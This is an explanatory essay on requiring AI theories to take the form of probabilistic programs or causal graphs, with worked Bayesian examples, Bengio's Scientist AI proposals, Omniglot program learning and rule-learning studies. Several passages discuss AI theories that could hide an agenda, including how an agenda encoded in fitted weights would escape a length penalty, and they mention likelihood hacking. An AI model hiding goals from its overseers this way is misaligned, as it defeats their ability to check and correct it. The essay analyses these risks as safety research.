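# Probabilistic Programs and Causal Graphs as Required Formats for Scientific Theories

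## Why require scientific theories to be programs or causal graphs

A probabilistic program is a program that makes random choices and is scored by how probable it makes the observed data. A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and it has no cycles. Either can express a theory, meaning a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to data, and statisticians and cognitive scientists have long used both for that purpose. Some AI safety researchers want to require AI systems to write their theories of the world as programs or graphs, so that people can read and check each theory before relying on it.

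The main alternative is a neural predictor, a neural network trained to predict the data without having to be readable. It stores what it learns in its weights, often billions of numbers that mean little to a person. But neural predictors are very accurate, so a restricted format, which allows only theories written in a given form, could reduce accuracy in return for readability. Measuring that loss requires a way to score theories against data.

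### Scoring two theories of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads, with the one tail on the sixth toss. A learner has two theories. One is that the coin is fair. The other is that the coin has a fixed bias θ, its chance of landing heads, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the tosses. These two theories form the learner's hypothesis class, the set of all theories it may consider.

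The fair-coin theory gives this sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, as it would any other sequence of ten. The unknown-bias theory needs one more step. For any given θ the sequence has probability θ⁹(1 − θ). Nobody knows θ, so the theory's own probability for the data is the average over all its values:

∫₀¹ θ⁹(1 − θ) dθ = 1/10 − 1/11 = 1/110

This average over the unknown quantities is the marginal likelihood. The unknown-bias theory makes the tosses 1024/110, or about 9.3, times as probable as the fair-coin theory does. (Counting nine heads in any order multiplies both figures by ten and leaves the ratio alone.)

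Averaging over θ already lowers the probability that a vague theory assigns to the data. A theory that fixed θ = 0.9 in advance would have given the sequence a probability of about 1/26. The unknown-bias theory gives it only 1/110 because it also averages over coins that land heads half the time or hardly ever. With seven heads instead of nine, the same kind of integral gives 1/1320, which is lower than the fair-coin theory's probability.

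The learner also needs a prior, the probability it gives each theory before it sees any data. It multiplies each theory's prior by its marginal likelihood, then rescales the results to add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each theory after the data. If the two priors are equal, the unknown-bias theory has a posterior probability of 90 percent.

Many Bayesian proposals set a theory's prior by its length in some fixed language, halving the prior for every extra bit. If the unknown-bias theory takes 2 more bits to write than the fair-coin theory (an invented figure, since the true one depends on the language), its prior falls by a factor of 4 relative to the fair coin's. Its lead then shrinks from a factor of 9.3 to 2.3, and its posterior drops from 90 percent to 70 percent. It still leads after nine heads, but it would not after eight. With eight heads, its marginal likelihood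 is 1/495, about twice the fair coin's, so the penalty puts the fair coin ahead by about two to one. In close cases, the result therefore depends on the language used to measure length.

The learner can predict the next toss without choosing between the theories. The probability of heads is 1/2 under the fair-coin theory and, after nine heads in ten tosses, 10/12 under the unknown-bias theory. The average of the two, weighted by the theories' posterior probabilities, is 0.80 without the length penalty and 0.73 with it.

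### The same theory as a program

As a probabilistic program, the unknown-bias theory takes three lines:

```
bias = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
for toss in tosses:
    observe(Coin(bias), toss)
```

The `sample` step draws a value at random, here a bias between 0 and 1. The `observe` step takes a toss that really happened and multiplies the run's weight by the probability the program gives that toss. A run that draws a bias of 0.8 ends with a weight of 0.8⁹ × 0.2, about 0.027, while a run that draws 0.3 ends with about 0.000014. Over very many runs, the average weight approaches 1/110, the marginal likelihood again, and the draws with the most weight show which biases are now probable. The program for the fair-coin theory omits the first line and has 0.5 in place of the bias.

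Every assumption about the coin is now on the page. One bias governs all ten tosses, and no toss affects the next. A reader who suspects that somebody swapped the coin halfway through can point to the line that rules it out, change it, and score the new program on the same data. (The score means something only if the `observe` lines describe the data fairly, and a program can sometimes raise it by other means, which researchers call likelihood hacking.)

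A drawback of probabilistic programs is that they can require a lot of computation. Averaging over a single unknown bias is easy. In a program with a hundred unknowns, nearly every random run may finish with a weight close to zero, and a good estimate of the average may need more runs than is practical.

### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model can represent actions, which the coin program cannot. It consists of a causal graph and a rule that computes each variable from its direct causes and noise. For example, a model of a garden could have three variables, for rain, the sprinkler, and the grass. Rain falls on 30 percent of days. A sensor keeps the sprinkler off when it rains, and on dry days the sprinkler runs with probability one half. The grass is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran. The graph has arrows from rain to sprinkler, from rain to grass, and from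 sprinkler to grass.

A neighbor who sees that the sprinkler is off has evidence of rain. The sprinkler is off on 65 days in 100 (the 30 rainy ones and half of the 70 dry ones), and the grass is wet on 30 of those 65, so the neighbor should put the chance of wet grass at 46 percent. If the neighbor instead turns the sprinkler off without looking at the sky, that gives no evidence of rain, and the chance of wet grass is 30 percent. Setting a variable in the model means cutting the arrows that lead into it, replacing its rule with a constant, and leaving all the other rules unchanged. Turning the sprinkler off is usually written do(sprinkler = off).

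A rival theory could reverse the first arrow, so that the sprinkler influences the weather. With suitable probabilities, it would fit every record of rain, sprinkler and grass as well as the sensible theory does, but it would still predict a 46 percent chance of wet grass after the neighbor's meddling. Passive records alone cannot distinguish the two theories, however many there are, and this also limits algorithms that search for causal graphs in data. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio argues that this kind of ambiguity is a safety problem, because ordinary training tends to settle on one of the many explanations that fit, and the resulting system can be confidently wrong about the effects of an action. He would rather have the system keep all the plausible explanations, write them as computer programs, which can express any computable function,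 and give each a prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, the rule behind the 2-bit penalty on the coin.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, has since turned the idea into a research program. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents trained to imitate people and maximize rewards will acquire goals that nobody chose. They propose an alternative, the Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting on the world.

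It has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model takes in observations and outputs causal theories, each with its posterior weight. The theories consist of statements in natural or formal language, linked by cause and effect, some of them about things nobody has observed. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, ideally averaged over all the theories, as the coin learner did with its two.

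This second part is a neural network because exact averaging is infeasible. It is easy to state how probable wet grass is when it rains. But the probability of rain given wet grass depends on everything else that could have wetted the grass, and a model of the whole world contains too many possible causes to consider them all. The network learns to approximate the answer, and it can train on synthetic examples that the world model generates.

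Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to explain why learning the rules should be separate from working out answers. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large network. The researchers expect the same to be true of the world, so a system should need far less data to find the rules than to learn all the answers directly. They concede that methods that split the work this way have generally done worse when the system had to learn the rules itself, as it would here.

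The split also helps with safety. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that a certain action will kill people. A system that has settled on the other theory would allow the action. A system that averages over both theories would report a large risk, and a guardrail that blocks actions above some threshold of predicted harm would stop the action.

Readable theories are of little use if they predict badly. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach can be far more interpretable than a single large network trained end to end and still reach "as strong or stronger predictive power". They argue that the world model can break a theory into many small mechanisms, each with a few variables and their direct causes, and that such mechanisms should carry over better to new conditions. The inference network does the heavy computation and,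 they argue, does not need to be readable. The paper reports no test of these arguments against a large network. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods for generating theories only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Ten bits of hidden agenda

Bengio and colleagues consider the worry, which they credit to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that a theory could explain the data and also contain instructions that serve an agenda. They respond that the length prior penalizes such a theory, because an agenda takes extra bits to write. Ten extra bits cut a theory's prior probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more than ten. They add that the agenda would probably spoil some predictions and would compete for the limited computation available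 to the inference machine. They also caution that "more research is needed to understand this threat model."

The factor of 1,024 compares the priors of two individual theories. But ten bits can take 1,024 different values, and if each gave a valid theory, their combined prior would roughly equal the plain theory's. So the argument depends as much on how rare agendas are as on how long they are. Nearly all of the possible ten-bit additions must be useless or harmless, which is plausible because working plans are rare among random strings.

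### What changed in 2026

Bengio (2025) later made an argument from rarity in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, using Go as an illustration. If one move in a hundred is good and a player must find about a hundred good moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A network that steered the world toward a goal against human resistance would need a comparable run of well-aimed outputs, so such networks should make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. This argument is about the share of networks, whereas the ten-bit argument was about theories.

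LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, published the formal version in mid-2026 with a changed design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor, an Explainer and a guardrail. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a plain-language statement, with some context, and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. The Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question, sometimes with a graph connecting them. The Predictor rates these statements, and the system averages over several such sets. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of a designated harm too much.

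In the mathematics, a theory is still a structural causal model like the garden example. There are too many variables to list, so Bengio and colleagues treat the model as a program that takes a variable and returns its rule. They put no limit on the program's length, but suggest a prior that falls exponentially with length. These programs now define the ideal posterior that training aims for, and no part of the system has to write one out in full. A user can read the Explainer's few statements, but these are optional because the Predictor may also answer directly.

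Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero. They require predictions to flow through a causal model that people can inspect, and they expect this to make goals harder to hide. Under the formal design, this holds only for answers that pass through the Explainer, and direct answers bypass it.

The new design does use small causal theories in training. The data distinguish facts from claims. For example, they record a Flat Earth website's assertion that the Earth accelerates upward only as something the website asserted. The Explainer must then consider the truth of the assertion as one possible cause of the record, along with others such as the writer's intentions. The design also uses the do() operation, because a published forecast can change what it forecasts. The Predictor must therefore treat its own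 released answer as a variable that someone has set, which may change its estimates of later events but must not change its estimates of earlier ones.

The safety result says that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. The proof takes a few lines, so the safety case depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, a pattern that few networks with a given loss would show by chance. They argue that C should be small because training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world, and so does not directly favor dangerous networks. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either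 number directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, lists what the argument leaves out, including deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agents built on top of the Predictor.

The claim about predictive power has become more modest. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues claim no fundamental loss relative to a language model, because a Predictor close to its ideal could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word probabilities if asked about statements of the form "the text continues with this word." They have not tested whether current training methods can produce such a Predictor, and their accuracy guarantees apply in the limit of ever more data and computation. The press release contains the stronger claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which has not yet been measured for a system of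 finite size.

### Theories that contain a neural network

Writing theories in a readable format does not guarantee that the system's answers will be readable. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine's answer to a particular question to remain generally uninterpretable, and often to be more precise than anything the readable explanation yields. They compare this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a splash by intuition. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the number would still come from a network. On its research page, LawZero describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable," which is more than the 2025 paper promises. In the discussion after his talk, Bengio also said he could not completely rule out that a variable's meaning drifts away from the sentence that names it,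 and he proposed tests to catch this.

A second concession relaxes the format requirement by letting the world model propose, as a last resort, a theory that specifies the parameters of a specialized machine-learning predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare, because such a theory is long and the prior favors any compact theory that explains the data equally well. There are good reasons to allow this exception. The equations of quantum physics are short, but nobody can solve them for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations. Bengio notes in his post that some of these approximations are purely numerical fits, though their variables still have names and definitions.

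If any program or graph is allowed, however, the format excludes nothing. A neural network is a program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the products, applies a simple function and repeats. Adding an `observe` line after those steps makes it a valid probabilistic program. A neural network can also be written as a causal graph with one arrow from input to output, where the rule on that arrow contains a billion fitted numbers. Because the hypothesis class then includes every neural predictor, the requirement doesn't reduce accuracy, but a person who reads the theory learns as little as they would from the bare network.

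The learner is still restricted because storing numbers in a program takes bits, and each bit lowers the program's prior. A third theory of the coin, for example, could be a program that prints the ten tosses as they fell. It gives the data probability 1, but storing the list takes about 10 bits, which lowers its prior by a factor of 1,024. If the rest of the program is the same length as the fair-coin program, the two theories have equal posterior probability, so memorizing the tosses gives no advantage.

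With enough data, a length prior can favor a large network over a compact theory. A network with a million weights, at 16 bits each, takes 16 million bits to describe. If it predicts each observation better than the best compact theory by a tenth of a bit, it makes up for that length after 160 million observations, which is a small number compared with the amount of text that language models train on. From then on the prior favors the network, unless somebody finds a compact theory that predicts as well. A designer who still wants readable theories has to limit how many fitted numbers a theory may contain and accept any loss of accuracy.

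Fitted numbers also weaken the ten-bit argument, which assumes that an agenda makes a theory longer. If a theory already stores a million weights at fixed precision, changing their values doesn't change its length, so an agenda encoded in the weights need not add any bits. The agenda could still make the predictions less accurate, but the length penalty, the only part of the argument with a definite number, no longer applies.

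### Measuring the cost

Admitting only theories in the restricted format can limit a learner's capability by reducing its accuracy and coverage and by requiring more computation and labor. The best program or graph may predict less accurately than a network trained on the same data. Coverage falls when neither people nor machines manage to write a theory in the format for some questions. If those questions are left out of the evaluation, the format can look excellent on accuracy.

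Searching for theories and averaging over their unknowns both take computation. The search can also miss a good theory without any sign of failure, because a generator that never tries a theory gets no training signal about it. Bengio calls these missed theories missing modes and considers them the really serious danger, since an overlooked theory may be the one that predicts harm. He would reduce the risk by letting the AI read the scientific literature and treat every theory in it as a candidate. A prior that favors short descriptions would also favor these theories, because a reference to a published article takes few bits.

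People have to design the language, choose its building blocks, and write or at least review the theories. A hand-made program may match a network on one experiment after a specialist has spent months on it, but that is little evidence of how well such programs would do on the next thousand experiments.

For accuracy there is a convenient ratio, completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a theory attains:

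completeness = (baseline error − theory error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

Take some invented numbers. A theory predicts which of two options people will pick. Guessing 50–50 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.25, the theory gets 0.16, and the best possible predictor would get 0.10. Completeness is then 0.09/0.15, or 60 percent. The best achievable error is above zero because the same person, given the same choice twice, does not always choose alike. Other measures of error fit the formula equally well, such as negative log-likelihood, the average surprise of a model at each observation, in natural-log units called nats. (The fair-coin theory scores 0.69 nats on every toss, whichever way it lands.)

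The weak point is the last term, the best achievable error. Nobody knows its value, so researchers commonly substitute the error of the best neural predictor they have trained. If a better network reaches 0.07, the theory's completeness falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though the theory hasn't changed. When data are scarce, the network trains badly, so the gap between it and the theory looks small, and a mediocre theory can score as nearly complete, or even above 100 percent.

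## Learning concepts as programs: handwritten characters and logical rules

For handwritten characters, programs predicted better than the neural networks of their day. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system that sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and writes a short probabilistic program for drawing it. The system then recognized new drawings of the character about as well as people did, and made a quarter as many errors as a standard neural network.

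The researchers call the method Bayesian program learning. They tested it on Omniglot, a dataset they had built from an online encyclopedia of writing systems. Omniglot has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, including Hebrew, Korean, Greek and a few invented for television shows and video games. Online workers copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the dataset records their drawing movements as well as the finished images.

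### From pen strokes to a program

The system learned from 30 of the alphabets, called the background set, and the researchers kept the other 20 for testing. They cut the background set's pen movements wherever the pen paused, which gave about 55,000 short pieces. An algorithm then sorted the pieces into 1,250 groups by shape and size. Each group is a primitive, a typical small pen movement. A primitive consists of five points that define a curve, and the positions of the points can vary somewhat.

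To invent a character, the system picks a number of strokes and a number of primitives for each stroke. It then picks the primitives one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the primitive before. Each stroke also gets a relation, which determines where it begins. It can begin at a position of its own, at the start or end of an earlier stroke, or somewhere along an earlier stroke. Lake and colleagues give an example that looks like this in words:

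```
stroke 1: primitive 17, then primitive 17; begins at its own position
stroke 2: primitive 42; begins along the first piece of stroke 1
```

The program draws the character slightly differently each time it runs. It shifts the points of each curve a little, as an unsteady hand would, then rescales and moves the whole drawing. A model of ink spreads the pen's path over a grid of 105 by 105 pixels, blurs it, and flips some pixels at random. Every step has a known probability, so the system can score an image by its probability under a given program, as the `observe` line did for the coin.

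Going from an image back to a program is much harder. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, and Lake and colleagues found general-purpose random search slow and likely to get stuck. They instead wrote a search for this task that thins the ink to a line one pixel wide and treats it as a set of paths that meet at forks. A simulated pen follows the paths at random until it has covered them all, and is more likely to go straight on at each fork. Lifting the pen counts as a 45-degree turn, and retracing a line as a 90-degree turn. The system collects up to 150 of these walks, divides their strokes into primitives, and keeps the most probable candidates. It then adjusts the curves to fit the original image.

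For one image in the paper, the five best programs had log-probabilities of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. To compare a second image with the first, the system keeps the strokes and relations of each program and adjusts only the small variations, such as the exact curves and positions. It then calculates how probable the second image is. In the same example, another drawing of the character scored −646, while drawings of two different characters scored −1,276 and −1,794. (The system also makes the comparison in the other direction, from the second image to the first. This would change nothing if the search were exact, but it improved the results in pilot tests.)

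These scores show a problem with averaging over theories, as Bengio and colleagues want to do. A lead of 88 in natural logs makes the first program about 10³⁸ times as probable as the second, so the average depends almost entirely on the first. Lake and colleagues noticed this when the system drew new examples, because it kept using the best program and ignored the rest. They replaced the probabilities with weights based on rank, so that the second program counted half as much as the first. They attributed the problem more to the model of drawing than to the search. An image has 11,025 pixels, which the model treats as independent once the path is set, so small differences in fit add up. If a guardrail relied on the second-best theory to warn of harm, probabilities this uneven would stop it from giving the warning.

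### One example and twenty candidates

In the main test, the program learner and 40 people had to match a new drawing to one of 20 characters from the same alphabet, given one example of each. Guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. The program learner made errors on 3.3 percent of 400 trials across ten alphabets. The people, who each did one trial per alphabet, made errors on 4.5 percent. The program learner therefore made about 13 mistakes and the people 18, so it did about as well as they did, though they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

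Lake and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, to tell apart the 964 characters of the background set. It matched new characters by comparing the activity they produced in its last hidden layer, and had an error rate of 13.5 percent. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0 percent after training on extra, distorted copies of the images.

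However, the program learner's accuracy depended on choosing a suitable family of programs and setting its variation well, not only on using programs. When Lake and colleagues allowed only one continuous stroke per character, the learner had an error rate of 14.0 percent, slightly higher than the convolutional network's. When they tripled the learner's setting for variation between drawings of the same character, the error rate was 11.0 percent.

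The programs could also do things that the two networks could not, such as drawing new examples of a character. Judges compared nine human drawings of a new character with nine by the program learner and tried to identify the machine's set. They were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and 59 percent of the time when they watched films of a person and the program learner drawing the same character.

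### Neural networks catch up

Researchers soon reported much lower error rates for neural networks, but they tested most of these networks on an easier task. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of results. Many papers had used a version of the task in which the candidates come from different alphabets. A Greek letter is easier to find among Korean, Hebrew and Tagalog characters than among other Greek letters, because alphabets differ in style. This version also had more training data. Researchers used 40 background alphabets and rotated each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to create three more, for a total of 4,800 characters.

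Lake and colleagues retrained the prototypical network, a leading method, for the original test. Its error rate rose from 4.0 to 13.7 percent, about the same as that of the 2015 convolutional network. Most of the difference seems to come from the training data. When they added rotated characters to the 30 alphabets, the error rate on the original test was 6.0 percent, so the easier candidates and the ten extra alphabets account for only about 2 points of the 9.7-point increase.

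By then, one network had already beaten the program learner on the original test. The attentive recurrent comparator, which compares two images by switching repeatedly between them, had an error rate of 1.5 percent after training on rotated and distorted characters. But this figure depends on the assumption that the 20 drawings in a batch show 20 different characters, so that each match rules out a candidate for the other drawings. Without that assumption, the error rate was about 2.3 percent, according to figures in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021).

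Polis and Ilin, of Aalto University in Finland, then made slightly fewer errors than the program learner without using any rotated or distorted images. Their network, AttentiveMatcher, divides each image into a grid of 256 regions, relates the regions within each image to one another, and then compares them across the two images. Its error rate was 2.5 percent, or zero when the drawings could be assumed to show 20 different characters. The 2.5 percent is the fairer comparison, because the program learner classified each drawing separately and people saw only one trial per alphabet. At that rate, the network made about 10 mistakes in 400 and the program learner made 13, which is too close to show that either is better.

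The table gives error rates on the original test, where people erred 4.5 percent of the time. None of its figures depend on the assumption about different characters.

| System | 30 alphabets | 30 alphabets plus turned or distorted images | 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program learner | 3.3% | – | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | – | 23.2% |
| Siamese network | – | 8.0% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 6.0% | 30.1% |
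| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | 2.3% | – |
| AttentiveMatcher | 2.5% | 1.8% | 21.0% |

The last column shows the program learner's remaining advantage. With only five background alphabets, it did almost as well as before, while AttentiveMatcher's error rate rose to 21 percent. Lake and colleagues consider this test closer to human experience, since most people know only one or a few alphabets. Adding rotated characters to the five alphabets lowered AttentiveMatcher's error rate to 4.9 percent, nearly level with the program learner. However, that step relied on a person's knowledge that a letter turned on its side makes a plausible new letter.

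### What the researchers built in

The program learner could manage with five alphabets because its designers had already built in a lot of knowledge about writing. They specified that a character consists of strokes, that a stroke consists of smaller movements called primitives, and that a stroke can begin in one of four ways. They also wrote the model of ink and the search that turns images into programs. The system learned the primitives, and how often each one follows another, from recorded pen movements. It then estimated how often strokes begin in each of the four ways by fitting programs to background images. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the causal structure is "prewired" and suggest that a later system might learn it.

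The pen recordings alone do not explain the result. Polis and Ilin also trained AttentiveMatcher on pen paths instead of images, and its error rate rose to 14.5 percent with 30 alphabets and 55.3 percent with five. This network also received the pen paths of the test characters, which the program learner never saw. Polis and Ilin suspect that the image version did better because its convolutional layers recognize a shape wherever it appears in the image, while the pen-path version had to learn to do this.

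The programs are short, but they rely on a large number of fitted values. There are 1,250 primitives, so a full table of which one follows which has about 1.6 million entries. The 55,000 recorded pieces can fill only a small part of it, and a smoothing formula supplies the rest. Still, each entry simply gives how often one pen movement follows another, so a person can look up any entry that seems suspicious.

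Lake and colleagues had recordings of how people drew each character, but scientists rarely have a recording of the process that produced their data. Nobody can observe the steps by which a person reaches a decision, for example. Without knowing how the characters were drawn, a team might well have written the version with one stroke per character, found that it did slightly worse than a neural network, and concluded that programs have no advantage. The harm done by a restricted format therefore depends heavily on how much its designers already know about the subject.

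Lake and colleagues expect the approach to extend to gestures, dance moves and spoken words, which also combine a limited set of parts. Their prototype for spoken words lacked a causal model of how people produce speech. Even for characters, they list features that people see but the programs leave out, such as symmetry, parallel lines and the optional crossbar on a 7.

### Logical rules as a theory of people

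A program that serves as a theory of human learning should make the same errors people make, unlike a program built only to recognize characters, which should make as few as possible. Psychologists have based such theories on the idea of a language of thought, in which people form complex concepts by combining simple ones according to rules. In the Bayesian version, the simple concepts are a list of primitives such as "blue," "and," "or" and "not," and each hypothesis is a logical formula built from them.

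Bayesian models of this kind fit people's answers in rule-learning experiments better than earlier competing models did. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) compared one such model with several language models, using an experiment that Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman published in 2016. Participants try to work out the rule that defines an invented adjective such as "wudsy." They see sets of one to five objects that vary in size, color and shape, say which ones they think are wudsy, and then learn the right answers. Each rule has 25 sets, or about 75 objects, and answers from about 22 people.

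Of the experiment's 112 rules, 34 can be written using only "and," "or," "not" and "either but not both," as in "blue or small." The remaining 78 also depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object." They require first-order logic, which adds "some" and "all."

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the Bayesian model learns. Suppose the only candidates are "blue" and "blue or small," the longer rule has one-eighth the prior probability of the shorter one, and answers follow the true rule 95 percent of the time. At first the model gives a small green circle a 15 percent chance of being wudsy. Then the participant learns that one such circle is wudsy. This is 19 times as probable under the longer rule as under the shorter one, so the odds now favor the longer rule 19 to 8, and the chance for the next small green circle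 rises to 68 percent. As a theory of people, the model predicts that about 68 percent of participants will now say yes. Researchers can repeat the calculation for every object to get a learning curve and compare it with the human one.

The Bayesian model learned too well to match human performance. In the last quarter of each list, it labeled 99.4 percent of objects correctly on the 34 simpler rules, compared with 93.2 percent for people. On the first-order rules, it scored 88.1 percent and people scored 79.2 percent. It also learned some rules that people generally failed to learn.

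### A tuned language model fits people better

Loo and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked language models to label each object true or false. Without any special training, Gemma-7B, an open Google model with about seven billion weights, did about as well as people. Across all the rules, it labeled 84.0 percent of objects correctly in the last quarter, compared with 83.5 percent for people.

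To see whether the model could also learn as people do, the researchers tuned about 2 percent of its weights to match the share of participants who had called each object wudsy. They then tested it on new lists of objects for the same rules. The tuned model accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in people's answers, more than the Bayesian model did, and its fit was also significantly better in a rule-by-rule comparison. Another copy, tuned on the correct labels, was 92.7 percent accurate but explained only 57.6 percent of the variance. So the first copy's close fit depended on learning people's mistakes as well as the rules.

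Loo and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the Bayesian model's parameters were also fitted to human answers. But 2 percent of seven billion is about 140 million adjustable parameters, which makes the language model far more flexible than the Bayesian model, and it might have memorized how people respond to each rule. To check this, the researchers tuned a copy on 92 of the 112 rules and tested it on the other 20. It fit people's answers about as well as the copy tuned on all 112.

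The held-out rules were built from familiar concepts, though. The tuned model behaved almost exactly like the untuned one on two rules about which color is in the majority or minority, an idea absent from the 112. Even after the researchers tuned it on the minority rule, it explained only 22 percent of the variance on the majority rule. It also stayed near chance on "same color as another object," which both people and the Bayesian model learned. A researcher who thinks people use the idea of a majority can add it to a Bayesian model's primitives and see whether the fit improves. Piantadosi and colleagues had compared sets of primitives this way.

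### Reading the rules

The Bayesian model's hypotheses are already formulas, and the most probable one was logically equivalent to the true rule for 82.4 percent of the simpler rules. To get readable rules from GPT-4, Loo and colleagues asked it to state its rule before labeling each set. They then converted the statements into Python code with another language model and a good deal of checking by hand. GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 44.1 percent of the simpler rules and none of the first-order ones. It usually combined descriptions of examples it had seen. For "one of the smallest," it proposed "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))," which agreed with only 35 percent of the labels.

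GPT-4 mostly followed the rules it stated, even when they were wrong. Its labels agreed with its own rule 96.3 percent of the time on the simpler rules, while the Bayesian model's labels agreed with its most probable formula 90.2 percent of the time. Loo and colleagues attribute the Bayesian model's lower figure to its built-in noise, which lets it depart from its rule as a person might. But the tuned Gemma-7B, which predicted human learning best, was never asked to state its rules, so we don't know what they were.

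Even a formula can mislead a reader. For the rule "circle and blue," the Bayesian model's best formula was "larger than itself." No object is larger than itself, so the formula labels every object false. It still agreed with 91 percent of the labels because few of the objects were blue circles. A reader who knows some logic will notice the problem in a three-word formula, but could more easily miss it inside a long program.

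A written theory also stays the same from one year to the next. When Loo and colleagues retested the same version of GPT-4 in March 2025, eleven months after their first tests, its accuracy on first-order rules had fallen from 73.7 to 69.3 percent, probably because OpenAI had changed the model. Open models such as Gemma-7B avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

Loo and colleagues argue that language models may embody a new theory of human reasoning. But in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, Jake Russin, a Brown postdoctoral researcher who did not work on the study, points out that language models are trained to predict human writing, which encourages mimicking human thinking. So even when a model fits human behavior well, it is hard to tell whether it shares principles with people or has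 only learned to imitate them. The difference may not matter for predicting what people will do next, but a theory should also explain why they do it.

The Bayesian model may have lost because its theory is wrong, not because theories in this format must predict worse. It favors short rules, but Loo and colleagues suspect that people often do something closer to what GPT-4 did, adding "and" and "or" clauses to an old rule as new examples come in. This way of learning could also be written as a program, with a weaker preference for short rules and a step that revises the current rule after each mistake. The Brown study did not test such a program against the tuned Gemma-7B.

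## Probabilistic programs found by machine for time series, experiments and games

A researcher would have to write that revised theory of rule learning by hand. Computers can also search for programs that fit given data. This is called program synthesis, and it is easiest when the programming language has only a few building blocks. Programs found in such a language forecast short economic series better than two neural networks did.

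### A grammar for time series

*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) describes AutoGP, a system that writes programs to model time series such as monthly sales. Each program defines a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The main part of the program is the kernel, a formula for how closely the curve's values at any two times are related. For example, under a periodic kernel with a twelve-month period, this December's value is a good guide to next December's.

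AutoGP has a few base kernels, including Linear for a steady trend and Periodic for a repeating cycle. Its grammar can combine any two kernels by adding them, multiplying them or joining them at a changepoint, where the series switches from one pattern to another. The result is a new kernel, which can be combined again. Each grammar rule has a probability, so the grammar also gives each kernel a prior probability.

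Suppose, with invented figures, that a kernel is a single base kernel with probability 3/4, and that the three base kernels are equally likely, as are the three ways of combining kernels. Linear then has a prior of 3/4 × 1/3, or 1/4. Linear + Periodic has a prior of 1/12 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/192, which doubles to 1/96 because Periodic + Linear means the same thing. Before any data are seen, a linear trend is 24 times as probable as a linear trend with a cycle.

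Suppose monthly sales really do have both a trend and a yearly cycle. For simplicity, assume that the trend is known, that the cycle typically moves a month's sales about 10 units above or below it, and that random noise adds about 2 more. In the first year the two theories predict equally well, because there are no earlier data on how far each month departs from the trend. In the second year the plain trend is still off by about 10 units a month, while the theory with a cycle can use last year's figures and is off by about 3. Each month of the second year therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the theory with a cycle by about 3.6 on average. Three months are enough to overcome its handicap of 24 to 1, and by the end of the year the odds favor it by more than 200,000 to 1.

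If the trend reaches 150 in the third December, and the first two Decembers were 21 and 19 units above the trend, the forecast is 169.6. It falls slightly short of 170 because the prior is centered on no departure from the trend. The 95 percent interval runs from about 165 to 174. The trend alone gives a forecast of 150, with an interval from 130 to 170.

AutoGP has to infer the trend, the noise and the length of the cycle as well as the kernel. There is an exact formula for averaging over all the curves a kernel allows, as *Probabilistic structure discovery in time series data* (2016) explains, but a computer has to estimate the averages over kernels and their parameters by sampling. In its speed tests, AutoGP kept 48 candidate programs and gave them the data in growing batches. After each batch, it reweights the programs by how well they predicted the new points, and when the weights become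 too uneven, it replaces weak programs with copies of strong ones. It then tries random edits. Some edits place an existing kernel inside a larger one, so Linear can become Linear + Periodic without losing the slope already inferred.
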